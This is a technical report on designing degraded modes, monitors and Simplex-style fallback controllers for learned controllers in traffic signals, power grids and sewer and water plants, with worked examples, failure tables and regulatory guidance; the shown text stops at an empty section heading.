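# How learned controllers in traffic, power and water systems should behave when sensors or models degrade

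## Learned controllers in traffic, power and water systems, and how their inputs and models fail

Automatic controllers run traffic signals, power networks, sewers and water treatment plants. They read sensors, apply a rule to the readings and change a light, a voltage, a pump or a valve. For most of these systems' history, engineers wrote the rule by hand. A learned controller instead gets its rule from data or simulation, for example by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Learned controllers can use more information than a hand-written rule and act before a queue forms or a storm arrives. But they depend on sensor readings and on patterns learned under past conditions, and both go wrong in ordinary use.

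When that happens, the operator needs another way to run the system. A degraded mode is a defined way of operating with some sensors, links or models missing or untrusted. A monitor is a component that tracks the data, the model and the plant, and decides whether the learned controller may keep control. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a treatment works or a road junction. If the learned controller may not keep control, a fallback controller takes over, usually a simpler one with fixed rules. This switch is called a reversion.

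### What the controllers read and decide

A traffic signal controller decides which phase, a set of compatible traffic movements, gets green and for how long. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) distinguishes fixed-time control, which follows plans based on past traffic; actuated control, which applies simple logical rules to data from vehicle detectors; and adaptive control, which predicts and optimises. Learned controllers are adaptive. They typically take queue lengths, vehicle counts and the current phase as input, and in most published designs they choose the next phase and its duration. In *Sim2Signal*, a simulation benchmark by Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), controllers make a decision every 10 seconds.

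In a power network, a learned controller might adjust generator output or the devices that hold voltage steady, such as transformer taps and capacitor banks. Its inputs are voltages, line flows and whether each breaker is open or closed. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a 2020 prototype in the control centre of the grid company in Jiangsu, China. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software staff use to supervise the grid. It was designed to regulate voltage and cut transmission losses without overloading lines.

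Water systems change more slowly than traffic or power systems. In a combined sewer, which carries rain and sewage in the same pipes, heavy rain can overfill the storage tanks and spill untreated water into a river. *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems* (da Silva Gesser, Voos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the controller reads tank levels and outflows and operates the valve or pump at each tank's outlet. At a treatment plant, the main target for control is aeration, in which blowers push air into basins so that bacteria can break down pollution. The blowers use more than half of a plant's electricity. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) studies an aeration controller that combines oxygen and flow readings with laboratory samples, weather forecasts and electricity tariffs.

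Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a simulator, because a learner that tries out bad signal timings on a real road makes real queues. At each step the controller receives a state s (say, the queue in every lane and the phase now showing), takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that scores the result. Shorter queues might earn a higher reward. Training estimates the long-run value Q of taking each action in each state, which Chen and colleagues write as

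Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In operation, the controller takes the action with the highest Q for the state it reads. A neural network normally estimates Q because no table could hold every traffic state. The network returns a value even for states absent from its training.

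Other learned controllers divide forecasting and control between components. The French aeration system fits separate models to forecast pollution load and inflow, and an optimiser then chooses the aeration settings. Those settings depend on the accuracy of the forecasts, so faulty sensors and outdated models are a concern here too.

### Control layers and the cost of a bad decision

A learned controller usually proposes commands to a local controller at the junction, substation or pumping station, which carries them out and enforces hard limits. Protection devices act independently of both. In a traffic signal cabinet, for instance, the local controller holds every green for a minimum time, and a separate conflict monitor sets the lights flashing if two conflicting greens come on together. In a substation, a relay opens a breaker when the current is too high, without waiting for the control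 centre.

Live systems follow this arrangement. The controller in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) chooses only among allowable signal plans, and the French aeration system sends setpoints (target values) to the plant's existing automation. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated the local controller's role. When the learned controller requested a phase change that the signal program forbids, the program dropped the request and held the current phase. Some of the rule sets they tested ruled out roughly 43% of phase changes, so a controller trained without those rules would have many of its requests dropped.

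The lower layers check only whether a command is permissible, so they often let poor commands through. A minimum-green rule, for example, does not stop a controller from giving an empty road forty seconds of green while traffic waits on the other road. Bad decisions therefore often cause delay, extra expense or overflow before they compromise safety.

Aeration shows how uneven these costs can be. Too much air mainly wastes electricity, while too little risks breaking the legal limits on what the plant discharges. Abitbol and colleagues express the operator's best choice of aeration as

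a* = F⁻¹(τ), where τ = (ψ − p) / (φ + ψ)

Here F is the operator's probability distribution for the air that the plant will need, ψ is the unit cost of supplying too little, φ is the unit cost of supplying too much, and p is the electricity price. If a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess and the electricity price is small compared with both, τ is about 0.9, and the operator supplies enough air for nine in ten of the loads that might arrive. Better forecasts narrow F, which lets the plant save energy by running with a smaller margin, but leaves it with less spare air when a forecast is wrong. Abitbol and colleagues found that plants with the system coped better with extreme rain and pollution peaks, though a controller can anticipate a peak only while its data keep arriving.

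In some parts of these systems, the margin for error is small before people are at risk. A wrong action on a heavily loaded grid can overload a line. Protection equipment then disconnects it, neighbouring lines take up its flow, and a blackout can spread within minutes. A traffic queue may back up over a railway crossing or trap an ambulance. Sewers can overflow into streets and homes as well as rivers. In drinking water, too little disinfectant is an immediate health hazard. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that chemical dosing is already a commercial target for reinforcement learning, so designers can't assume that water systems respond slowly and tolerate errors.

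### Sensor faults

The table gives one example of each common fault. The numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | True condition | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 12 cars wait in a lane | Nothing, or a 0 that the software fills in |
| Stuck value | A sewer tank rises from 1.8 m to 2.6 m | 1.8 m throughout |
| Bias | Dissolved oxygen is 1.5 mg/L | 2.0 mg/L, from a probe that always reads 0.5 too high |
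| Slow drift | Ammonium stays at 2.0 mg/L for six weeks | 2.0 mg/L in the first week, 2.6 mg/L by the sixth |
| Noise | 8 cars wait throughout half a minute | 5, then 11, then 7 |
| Delay | Voltage has fallen to 94% of its nominal value | 100%, the value from two minutes ago |

The biased oxygen probe would lead an aeration controller to slow the blowers when the bacteria need more air. The drifting ammonium probe would lead it to waste a little more electricity each week. Sensors in wastewater plants also drop out routinely. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes full-scale plants whose sensors report at irregular, unsynchronised times and leave substantial gaps.

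A working sensor can also cover too little of the road. One of Al Rafi and colleagues' test settings limited detection to the last 10 metres before the stop line. Only about two cars fit in that space, so a queue of three produces much the same reading as a queue of fifteen. Delay can affect commands as well as readings. Real signal controllers often run a countdown before a requested phase starts, and the same benchmark included delays of 20 to 60 seconds, during which the queue that prompted the request can change.

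### When the model no longer fits

A learned controller can make mistakes even when every sensor is accurate, because the system has changed since the controller was trained. This is called distribution shift, a change in operating conditions that makes live data differ from the training data. An individual input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution.

The most familiar change is in demand. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gave WaterWorld the example of a football game, which an operator knows will raise demand but the company's software cannot foresee. Equipment changes too. If a utility replaces a pump with one that moves a fifth more water, ten minutes of pumping drains the tank further than the learned rule predicts. The layout of the network matters just as much. When a power line is out for maintenance, the same adjustment at a generator shifts voltages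 by different amounts, and a closed lane similarly changes how traffic responds to signals. Forecasts also go out of date. If the morning forecast put a storm at midnight but it arrives at nine in the evening, a controller still using that forecast may not have emptied its tanks.

Some of these changes take years, while others happen within an hour. Da Silva Gesser and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated sewer model may not stay calibrated, because wastewater patterns, seasonal runoff and land use keep shifting. On a shorter timescale, Al Rafi and colleagues imitated rain, snow and different vehicle loads by changing how simulated drivers follow the car in front, and controllers trained on dry-road behaviour performed worse.

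A sensor fault and a real change can produce the same reading. A vehicle count that falls to zero may mean a dead detector or a closed road. The controller should respond differently in each case, so a large part of monitoring is telling the two apart.

### Why a learned controller can fail differently from a fixed rule

A fixed-time signal plan does not use detectors, so a failed detector has no effect on it. An actuated controller is affected, but an engineer can read its rule and work out the response in advance. If the detector reports no vehicles, the controller will cut the green short or skip the phase. A learned rule is much harder to inspect because it is encoded in the weights of a neural network, and usually the only way to find out how it responds to an unusual input is to test it.

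Suppose fourteen cars are waiting on the northern approach to a junction and six on the eastern one when the northern detector fails and reports zero. The learned controller compares its Q values and gives green to the east. The northern queue grows to thirty, but the reading stays at zero and the controller keeps favouring the east. The comparison gives no sign of uncertainty, because some action always has the highest value. If the operator's performance log uses the same detector, the junction appears to be running well.

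A simple range check wouldn't catch this, because zero is a normal queue length. Training will have included plenty of empty lanes at night, but it may never have included an empty lane at eight in the morning with every lane around it full. That combination is out-of-distribution even though each number in it is ordinary.

Learned controllers do not always perform worse than fixed rules when sensors fail. A pump rule that depends on a single level sensor fails completely when that sensor sticks, whereas a controller that also reads rainfall and inflow might still start the pump. In Al Rafi and colleagues' simulations, failed detectors did less damage at the median than noise or a short detection zone. The size and direction of the error are hard to predict from the design, so designers have to measure them in tests.

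### Field use in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had ever deployed a traffic-signal controller based on reinforcement learning. Several AI signal systems now run on public roads, though published accounts give few details of how they were trained. One in San Anselmo, California, has controlled a busy junction since August 2025. It tracks road users, simulates upcoming traffic up to ten times a second and picks a timing, so its choices come at least partly from live simulation rather than a trained rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation credits it with cutting time spent at the junction by about 30%.

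Beijing has deployed larger systems. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a system at 19 junctions in Haidian district extends green lights by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic builds up, and average speed rose about 21% across 13 of them. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes another system at 62 junctions in Chaoyang district, which uses navigation data and roadside video, and reports that average delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15%.

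These are before-and-after figures, and none of the three accounts describes what the signals do when a camera fails. The Haidian report compares the new system with fixed timings, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that actuated control is the prevailing practice in the field and a more demanding comparison. That study also lists several obstacles that remain before reinforcement learning is ready for real junctions. Most of the research is still done in simulation, including *Sim2Signal*, which uses a second simulator to represent the real world.

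Power companies mostly use machine learning to forecast and advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists two current uses: forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and detecting unusual market prices. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries and identifies five mature uses, including renewable forecasting, alarm handling and congestion management. In late 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported similar uses in maintenance planning and demand forecasting, and quoted an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. Without that record, an engineer investigating a bad decision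 can't tell a faulty sensor from a faulty model.

Dispatch, the choice of which generators run and at what output, comes closer to control. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reported $20 million in savings from optimising it. The US Department of Energy is also paying for AI tools that support grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The Jiangsu prototype from 2020 is still the clearest example of a learned controller that acts on the grid by itself.

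Learned control is still largely absent from working sewer systems. The advanced installations that Da Silva Gesser and colleagues list in Barcelona, Quebec, Luxembourg and Copenhagen use optimisation or hand-written rules. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a controller built on large language models in simulation, using pumps that currently start and stop at set water levels. It cut flooding and overflow by 69% to 91% across ten simulated rainfall events. RLCore sells a reinforcement-learning product for live treatment plants, which runs on top of the existing controls and lets operators take over by hand. However, the savings of 15% to 20% that Rao quoted for one customer came from the company's own simulation.

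The best field evidence across the three sectors comes from French wastewater treatment. The water company Veolia has installed an AI aeration control system, made by the start-up Purecontrol, at more than 200 plants. Abitbol and colleagues analysed data from January 2022 to July 2025 for 164 plants, including some that did not yet have the system. They estimated that full-time AI control cut electricity use by 5.4% compared with the automation it replaced, with no loss of water quality.

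However, after a plant first switched the system on, AI controlled it for an average of only 58% of the time. Abitbol and colleagues sorted the hours of interruption by cause. Plant staff had not authorised AI control in 46% of those hours, and Purecontrol's own team had taken over manually in another 24%. The researchers attributed the remaining 30% to lost connections by elimination. During interruptions, the plants went back to fixed thresholds set either on site or by Purecontrol.

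## Specifying degraded modes before the controller is built

The French treatment plants ran without AI control for about two hours in every five, so their fallback thresholds were part of normal operation. A designer should therefore settle the degraded modes before building the learned controller. The usual tool is a table that lists each failure and how the system will run while it lasts. The table also affects what the utility buys. If the pumps must keep running when the control centre is unreachable, the station needs a local controller that can run them on its own, and perhaps a second level sensor.

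To draw up the table, the designer lists the inputs and how each can fail, estimates how long the plant can run on wrong commands before harm occurs, assigns a mode to each failure, and names who or what may change the mode.

This section uses a stormwater pumping station as an example, with illustrative numbers. Water collects in a tank, and pumps lift it into a larger sewer. A learned controller in the control centre chooses the pump speeds and sends them to the local controller at the station.

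### Inputs and the ways they fail

The station's obvious inputs are the tank level, the inflow, the rain forecast and the running status of each pump. The designer also needs to list the inputs that are easy to overlook until they fail, such as the data link, the power supply, the clock and the pump capacity stored in the software.

It helps to group faults that need the same response, because a table with a separate row for every sensor and every type of fault would be too long to use. A missing level reading and a reading of minus four metres can share a row, because a simple check catches both. A wrong but plausible reading needs its own row, because only a comparison with another sensor or a model will expose it.

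The table also needs rows for failures of the learned model. Conditions may be unlike its training data, its commands may arrive too late to be useful, or an update may make it worse. For each input, the designer should also note which of the simpler controllers use it, because a fallback that reads the same broken sensor won't help.

### How long the plant can run on wrong commands

For a tank, the estimate is simple arithmetic:

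t = V / (Q_in − Q_out)

Here t is the time until the tank overflows, V is the free space left in it, Q_in is the inflow and Q_out is the flow the pumps remove. Suppose the tank has 150 m³ of free space and a storm brings in 0.25 m³ a second. If a wrong command leaves the pumps off, the tank overflows in 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. In dry weather, with an inflow of 0.02 m³ a second, it would take about two hours to overflow. The table should use the storm figure, because the station exists to deal with storms.

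Those 10 minutes have to cover the whole response. If the pumps need two minutes to start and reach full flow, the monitor has to detect the fault and complete the reversion within eight. A technician who lives half an hour away would arrive too late, so the reversion has to be automatic.

The same reasoning applies to a junction. A turning lane with room for 12 cars fills in two minutes if six cars arrive each minute and the lane gets no green. Some faults have no such deadline. For an ammonium probe that slowly drifts upwards, a maintenance request is enough.

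### Ranking the failures

Engineers often rank failures with a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists what can break, why, and with what result. *Report on redundancy and impacts of data uncertainty* (Leitão, Carbajal and colleagues, 2016) contains one for CENTAUR, an EU-funded project to reduce urban flooding with a movable gate in the sewer. Level sensors send readings to a central hub, which controls how far the gate opens. The project partners scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, where a detection score of 5 means that staff would not notice the failure. They then multiplied the three scores to get a risk number between 1 and 125. The table shows five of the failures.

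| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the gate fails | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Power to the hub's transmitter and receiver fails | 2–3 | 4 | 4 | 32–48 |
| A level sensor becomes noisy | 2–3 | 4 | 3 | 24–36 |
| The gate jams | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Two or more sensors at one site read outside their range | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The analysis ranked power failures first, above every sensor fault. It recommended that the project give particular attention to the energy supply and, if possible, make interruptions easier to detect. A designer who considers only data quality could easily miss the risk of power failure.

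Bad sensor data is as severe as a loss of power to the gate, and its risk number is as low as 12 only because the partners assumed the system would almost certainly notice it. Out-of-range readings are easy to notice, but if grease fouled every sensor at a site in the same way, the readings would agree with each other and stay within range. If detection were scored at 5 and the other two scores stayed the same, the risk number would be 60.

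Multiplication can also hide severity. As Leitão and colleagues point out, scores of 2, 3 and 2 give the same product as scores of 4, 1 and 3, although the second failure is much more serious. It is safer to sort the rows first by severity and time to harm, and to use the risk number only to order rows that are otherwise similar.

The analysis also considers each failure separately. According to its notes, the gate is more likely to lose power during storms, when it is needed. The same storm could also cut power to the sensors. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that the designer assumed would fail independently. Leitão and colleagues recommend other methods for such cases, including fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

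CENTAUR's gate follows predefined rules, so the analysis has only a general entry for "problem with the algorithm", with a risk number of 18 to 27. The entries for power, links and sensors also apply to a learned controller, but its designer has to write the entries for its model.

### A ladder of modes

Most failures need one of a small number of responses, which form a ladder. Each step down depends on less equipment and less data.

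| Mode | At a junction | At a pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Full learned control | The learned controller chooses phases using every detector | The learned controller sets pump speeds from level, inflow and forecast |
| Learned control on reduced data | It continues without one camera, within tighter limits on green times | It continues without the forecast and keeps the tank emptier |
| Local adaptive rules | The junction's own detectors extend or end each green | Pumps start and stop at set water levels |
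| Fixed schedule | Lights follow a plan for the time of day | Pumps run on a timer |
| Safe stop | All signals flash | Pumps stop and the tank spills through its overflow |

Local adaptive rules need no link to the control centre and no learned model. A fixed schedule needs no sensors, only power and a clock. A safe stop should need no working controller. Choosing particular rules for the lower modes is a separate design problem.

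The system can skip steps as it degrades. If the link to the control centre fails, the pumping station switches straight to local adaptive rules because it can no longer receive commands. If the level sensor fails, the station drops further, to the timer, because the local rules also depend on that sensor.

The safe stop is often the hardest mode to define. A junction can fall back on flashing signals as a last resort, but a pumping station that stops in a storm will spill. CENTAUR has two default positions for its gate. When the sensor data are bad, the hub orders the gate fully open, which can flood areas downstream if a lot of water is held behind it. When the link fails, the gate stays where it is. If that leaves it closed while the water rises, a weir above the gate makes flooding nearby unlikely. A passive structure like this is valuable because it works without power, data or software.

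Shang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Priority Control of Intelligent Connected Dedicated Bus Corridor*, published a shorter ladder for a learned traffic controller. Their controller adjusts the lights along a 1.3 km road in Kunming, China, so that buses stop less often without holding up other traffic too much. It has three tiers:

- In normal operation, the system combines the buses' satellite positions with data from cameras and road sensors, and checks them against each other.
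- If one type of detector fails, it continues with the others and alerts staff.
- If all detectors fail, it raises a high-priority alarm and goes back to a coordinated signal plan for general traffic.

The scheme has the right outline, but an engineer could not build from it yet. It does not specify what to do when two of three data sources fail. It covers detectors that stop working, but relies on the cross-checks to catch readings that are wrong but plausible. Under the last tier, the system must also "maintain current signal timing until recovery", which is hard to reconcile with a return to the general plan. A programmer could load that plan or freeze whatever timing was running, including a green that the controller had just extended for a bus.

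Shang and colleagues tested the controller in simulation but did not test these failure tiers. Their results still give an idea of how much worse the last tier would perform. Buses stopped at junctions an average of 2.30 times under the general plan and 1.10 times under the learned controller, so a complete detector failure would roughly double the number of stops. An operator can use a figure like this to decide how quickly to send a repair crew.

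### What triggers a change, and who may make it

A ladder is only useful if each step has a definite trigger. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has published wording that cities can adapt when they buy adaptive signals. Under the sample requirements in FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, the system has to operate non-adaptively when:

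- a detector that the user has specified fails;
- the number of failed detectors at one signal controller exceeds a limit that the user sets;
- the number of failed detectors in a group of signals exceeds a limit that the user sets;
- a communications link that the user has specified fails.

The detector triggers catch different problems. Suppose a city allows one failed detector at each junction. If a junction cannot do without a particular detector, such as the one that shows when a queue is about to reach a railway crossing, the city can make that detector's failure a trigger by itself. A limit on failures across a group of junctions catches scattered faults, such as when six neighbouring junctions each lose one detector. None of them exceeds its own limit, but the system must coordinate the route without data from six detectors.

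The system must also stop adapting at scheduled times, or when an operator or outside system commands it to. The failure triggers are there so that the system can fall back to time-of-day plans, or let each junction run independently, without disrupting traffic.

The detector triggers count only detectors that the system has identified as failed, so a detector stuck at a believable value does not count towards any limit. Unfamiliar conditions need a different trigger. FHWA has a more general requirement that can provide one, under which the system operates non-adaptively whenever a user-defined condition is present. For a learned controller, that condition could be an alarm from the monitor that traffic no longer resembles the training data. FHWA's sample requirements leave every limit blank, and calculating good values is a separate task.

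The last column of the table names who or what may change the mode. FHWA advises agencies to describe failure scenarios in advance and to make clear "who is doing what" in each. The monitor, the local controller and any operator on duty should all be able to move the system to a lower mode, because doing so unnecessarily usually reduces efficiency only somewhat. Moving back up should require a named person or a defined check. Otherwise, a loose cable that fails every few minutes could switch the learned controller on and off all day.

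Who has authority over a learned controller has a large effect on how much it runs. At the French plants, most of the interrupted hours came from people's decisions rather than lost connections. A table that separates the utility's authority from the supplier's makes such interruptions easier to explain and reduce.

### A worked table for the pumping station

The table below applies these steps to the example station. Unless otherwise noted, the scenario is a storm with the pumps wrongly off. A float switch, a simple mechanical device that trips when water reaches a certain height, provides an independent check on the level sensor.

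| Failure | Time before harm | Mode | Who or what may restore full learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast more than an hour old | Hours, if no storm has started | Learned control on reduced data | The monitor, once new forecasts arrive |
| Inflow meter missing or stuck | 10 minutes | Learned control on reduced data | The monitor, once the meter agrees with the change in tank level |
| Link to the control centre down for 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Local adaptive rules | The monitor, after 30 minutes of steady connection |
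| Conditions unlike the training data | Assume 10 minutes | Local adaptive rules | A control engineer, after a review |
| Level sensor silent, or in conflict with the float switch | 10 minutes | Fixed schedule | A technician, after an inspection on site |
| Mains power lost | 10 minutes | Safe stop, until a generator starts | The duty operator |
| Two of these failures together | Assume less than 10 minutes | The lower of the two modes | Whoever may clear the more serious failure |

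The two-minute wait for the link uses a fifth of the available time. It keeps brief dropouts from causing a reversion, but the local controller still has to do something during the wait. If it holds the last command and that command was "pumps off", the tank gains 30 m³ of water. A shorter wait would be safer but would cause more unnecessary reversions.

The level sensor row shows why the designer should trace what each mode depends on. Otherwise, local adaptive rules would look like the natural choice. The timer may run the pumps when the tank is empty, so the station also needs protection that stops a pump when it draws air, without relying on the failed sensor.

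Each row should then become a requirement with numbers in it, such as "When the level sensor sends no valid reading for 60 seconds, the local controller shall start the fixed pump schedule within 10 seconds." A supplier can build to that requirement and the utility can test it, which neither could do with "The system shall handle sensor faults gracefully."

### Binding law and voluntary guidance

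Much of the official material is advice. FHWA's requirements are samples for agencies to adapt, and they bind a supplier once a city writes them into a contract. A later volume in the same series, *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (Brummond, Murillo and Ice, 2019), states that it is not a standard, specification or regulation.

The broadest guidance comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. Several of its recommendations correspond to parts of the degraded-mode table:

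- Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.
- Safety and incident procedures should include the new ways in which the AI system can fail, and how to bypass or replace it.
- Contracts with suppliers should state when the operator can switch AI features off.

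The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure unless a person is involved in the decisions. Human involvement is difficult to combine with a 10-minute deadline. One operator supervising forty pumping stations cannot review every pump command during a storm, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A practical compromise is to make reversion automatic but require a person's approval to return to learned control after a serious fault. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so a table that lists "manual operation" as a mode should also name people who still practise it. The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

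Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It allows this robustness to be provided through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback controller is therefore one recognised way to comply, though the article does not prescribe a particular design.

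Whether a learned controller counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* summarises the list in Annex III of the Act, which covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not name drainage or wastewater treatment.

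Some controllers in the named sectors are also excluded because they are not "safety components". The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes safety components as those whose failure could put people's life and health at risk. A controller that doses disinfectant into drinking water seems much more likely to qualify than one that trims pumping costs within limits set by other equipment. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give examples but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

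The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028. A controller that a utility specifies today could easily enter service after the first of those dates.

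The Act's harmonised technical standards are also late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Until the remaining standards appear, suppliers will have to find their own ways to show that a system copes with faults. A completed degraded-mode table with test results for each row would be useful evidence.

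## Pairing the learned controller with a simpler one that can take over

A degraded-mode table sets out how the plant should run after each failure, but it doesn't ensure that the plant changes mode early enough. If the pumps need five minutes to start, even a well-tested fallback controller will fail when it takes over two minutes before the tank overflows. The usual solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches to a simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe.

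### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to introduce new control software while a plant keeps running. They demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The architecture has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which may be too complex for anyone to verify;
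- a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which much of the literature calls the decision module.

A learned controller fits the high-performance role well because its rule is so hard to inspect.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to prove correct, but a slow textbook method is easy to prove correct. The computer runs the fast program under a time limit and checks that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, it uses the slow method instead. The list always comes out sorted, even if the fast program has many errors.

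Physical control is harder because there is no quick check that a pump speed or a green time was the right choice. Sha's monitor instead checks whether a command would keep the plant within the range that the simple controller can stabilise, which is easier. It rejects any command that might take the plant out of that range and allows the rest, even poor ones.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

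A utility's existing pump rules or signal plans can also serve as the simpler controller, even without a formal proof. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *RADICS* that if an operator already accepts the risks of the existing controller, the paired system should fail no more often than that controller. This holds only if the system switches to the existing controller in time.

### The recoverable set

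A plant's state, such as its water level and whether the pumps are running, is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. Admissibility is too weak a test for deciding when to switch controllers, because a tank one centimetre below its rim, with the pumps off and a storm coming in, is in an admissible state but will still overflow.

The monitor therefore uses the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant within its limits:

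R = { x₀ in A : if the fallback controller takes over at x₀, then x(t) stays in A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here A is the set of admissible states, x₀ is the state when the simpler controller takes over, and x(t) is the state a time t later. The condition must hold for every disturbance the design allows for, such as the heaviest storm.

The monitor has to act before the plant reaches the edge of R, because it checks the plant only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) applies a common rule at each time step. The designer shrinks R by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change times the length of a time step. The monitor switches to the simpler controller as soon as it finds the state outside this smaller set.

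### A worked example

A wet well is the chamber at a pumping station where sewage collects before the pumps lift it. Suppose one overflows at 4.00 m and its level rises by at most 0.05 m a minute with the pumps off. The fallback controller runs the pumps at full speed, which removes water at least as fast as any storm the station is designed for can bring it in.

The water level can rise 0.25 m in the 5 minutes the pumps take to start, so when the pumps are off, the recoverable set is every level up to 3.75 m.

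The monitor has to switch earlier than that. It samples the level once a minute and needs 3 minutes to confirm an alarm, during which the water can rise another 0.20 m. The sensor may also read 0.10 m too low. Together these give the switching level:

h = H − r (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) − e = 4.00 − 0.05 × (1 + 3 + 5) − 0.10 = 3.45 m

H is the overflow level, r is the fastest rate of rise, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times for sampling, detection and pump start, and e is the largest sensor error. Each extra minute of detection time lowers the switching level by 5 cm.

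| Detection delay | Switching level | Depth below overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.55 m | 0.45 m |
| 3 minutes | 3.45 m | 0.55 m |
| 10 minutes | 3.10 m | 0.90 m |
| 20 minutes | 2.60 m | 1.40 m |

A slow alarm also makes the learned controller less useful. Suppose the controller saves money by storing water between 1.00 m and 4.00 m until electricity is cheap. It loses 18% of that storage if the alarm takes 3 minutes, and almost half if it takes 20.

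At a junction, the limit that triggers the fallback may concern performance instead of safety. Wheatman and colleagues simulated a grid of four junctions run by a learned controller, with a fixed timer as the fallback. A monitor switched to the timer when the average speed of all cars fell below 4 metres a second. The learned controller did well on the traffic it had trained on. When the researchers cut the flow on seven of the eight entry roads from 500 vehicles an hour to 100, average speed under the learned controller alone fell to 3.42 metres a second, even with fewer cars, against 5.90 under the timer alone. With the monitor, the average was 4.66. With a second monitor, which simulated the next 100 seconds to predict a slowdown, it was 5.06.

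Reverting recovered only part of the loss because the first monitor could react only after the speed had dropped. Wheatman and colleagues therefore limit their method to systems where no single decision can cause total failure. Traffic queues usually meet that condition, but a heavily loaded power grid may not.

### What the guarantee assumes

Simplex can come with a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof holds only under certain conditions:

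- The plant starts inside the recoverable set.
- The monitor and the fallback controller run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises.
- Faults in the learned controller cannot corrupt the other two components, for example by overwriting their memory or using up their computing time.
- The model behind the recoverable set matches the real plant.
- The monitor knows the true state of the plant, to within a stated error.

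A utility can largely meet the middle conditions through careful engineering, such as running the fallback on the station's local controller. The last two are harder to maintain over years of operation.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) points out that physical damage can invalidate the original recoverable set. If a worn pump moves only half its rated flow, a storm may bring in water faster than the station can remove it. The true recoverable set then shrinks, perhaps to nothing, while the monitor still uses 3.45 m.

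The design adds a second monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour has moved from the model. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the fallback controller, even if the state still looks safe. The fallback controller is also built to tolerate a bounded amount of change in the plant. However, the proof assumes that no sensors or actuators fail, so it doesn't cover a stuck level sensor or a pump that won't start.

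### Checking each command

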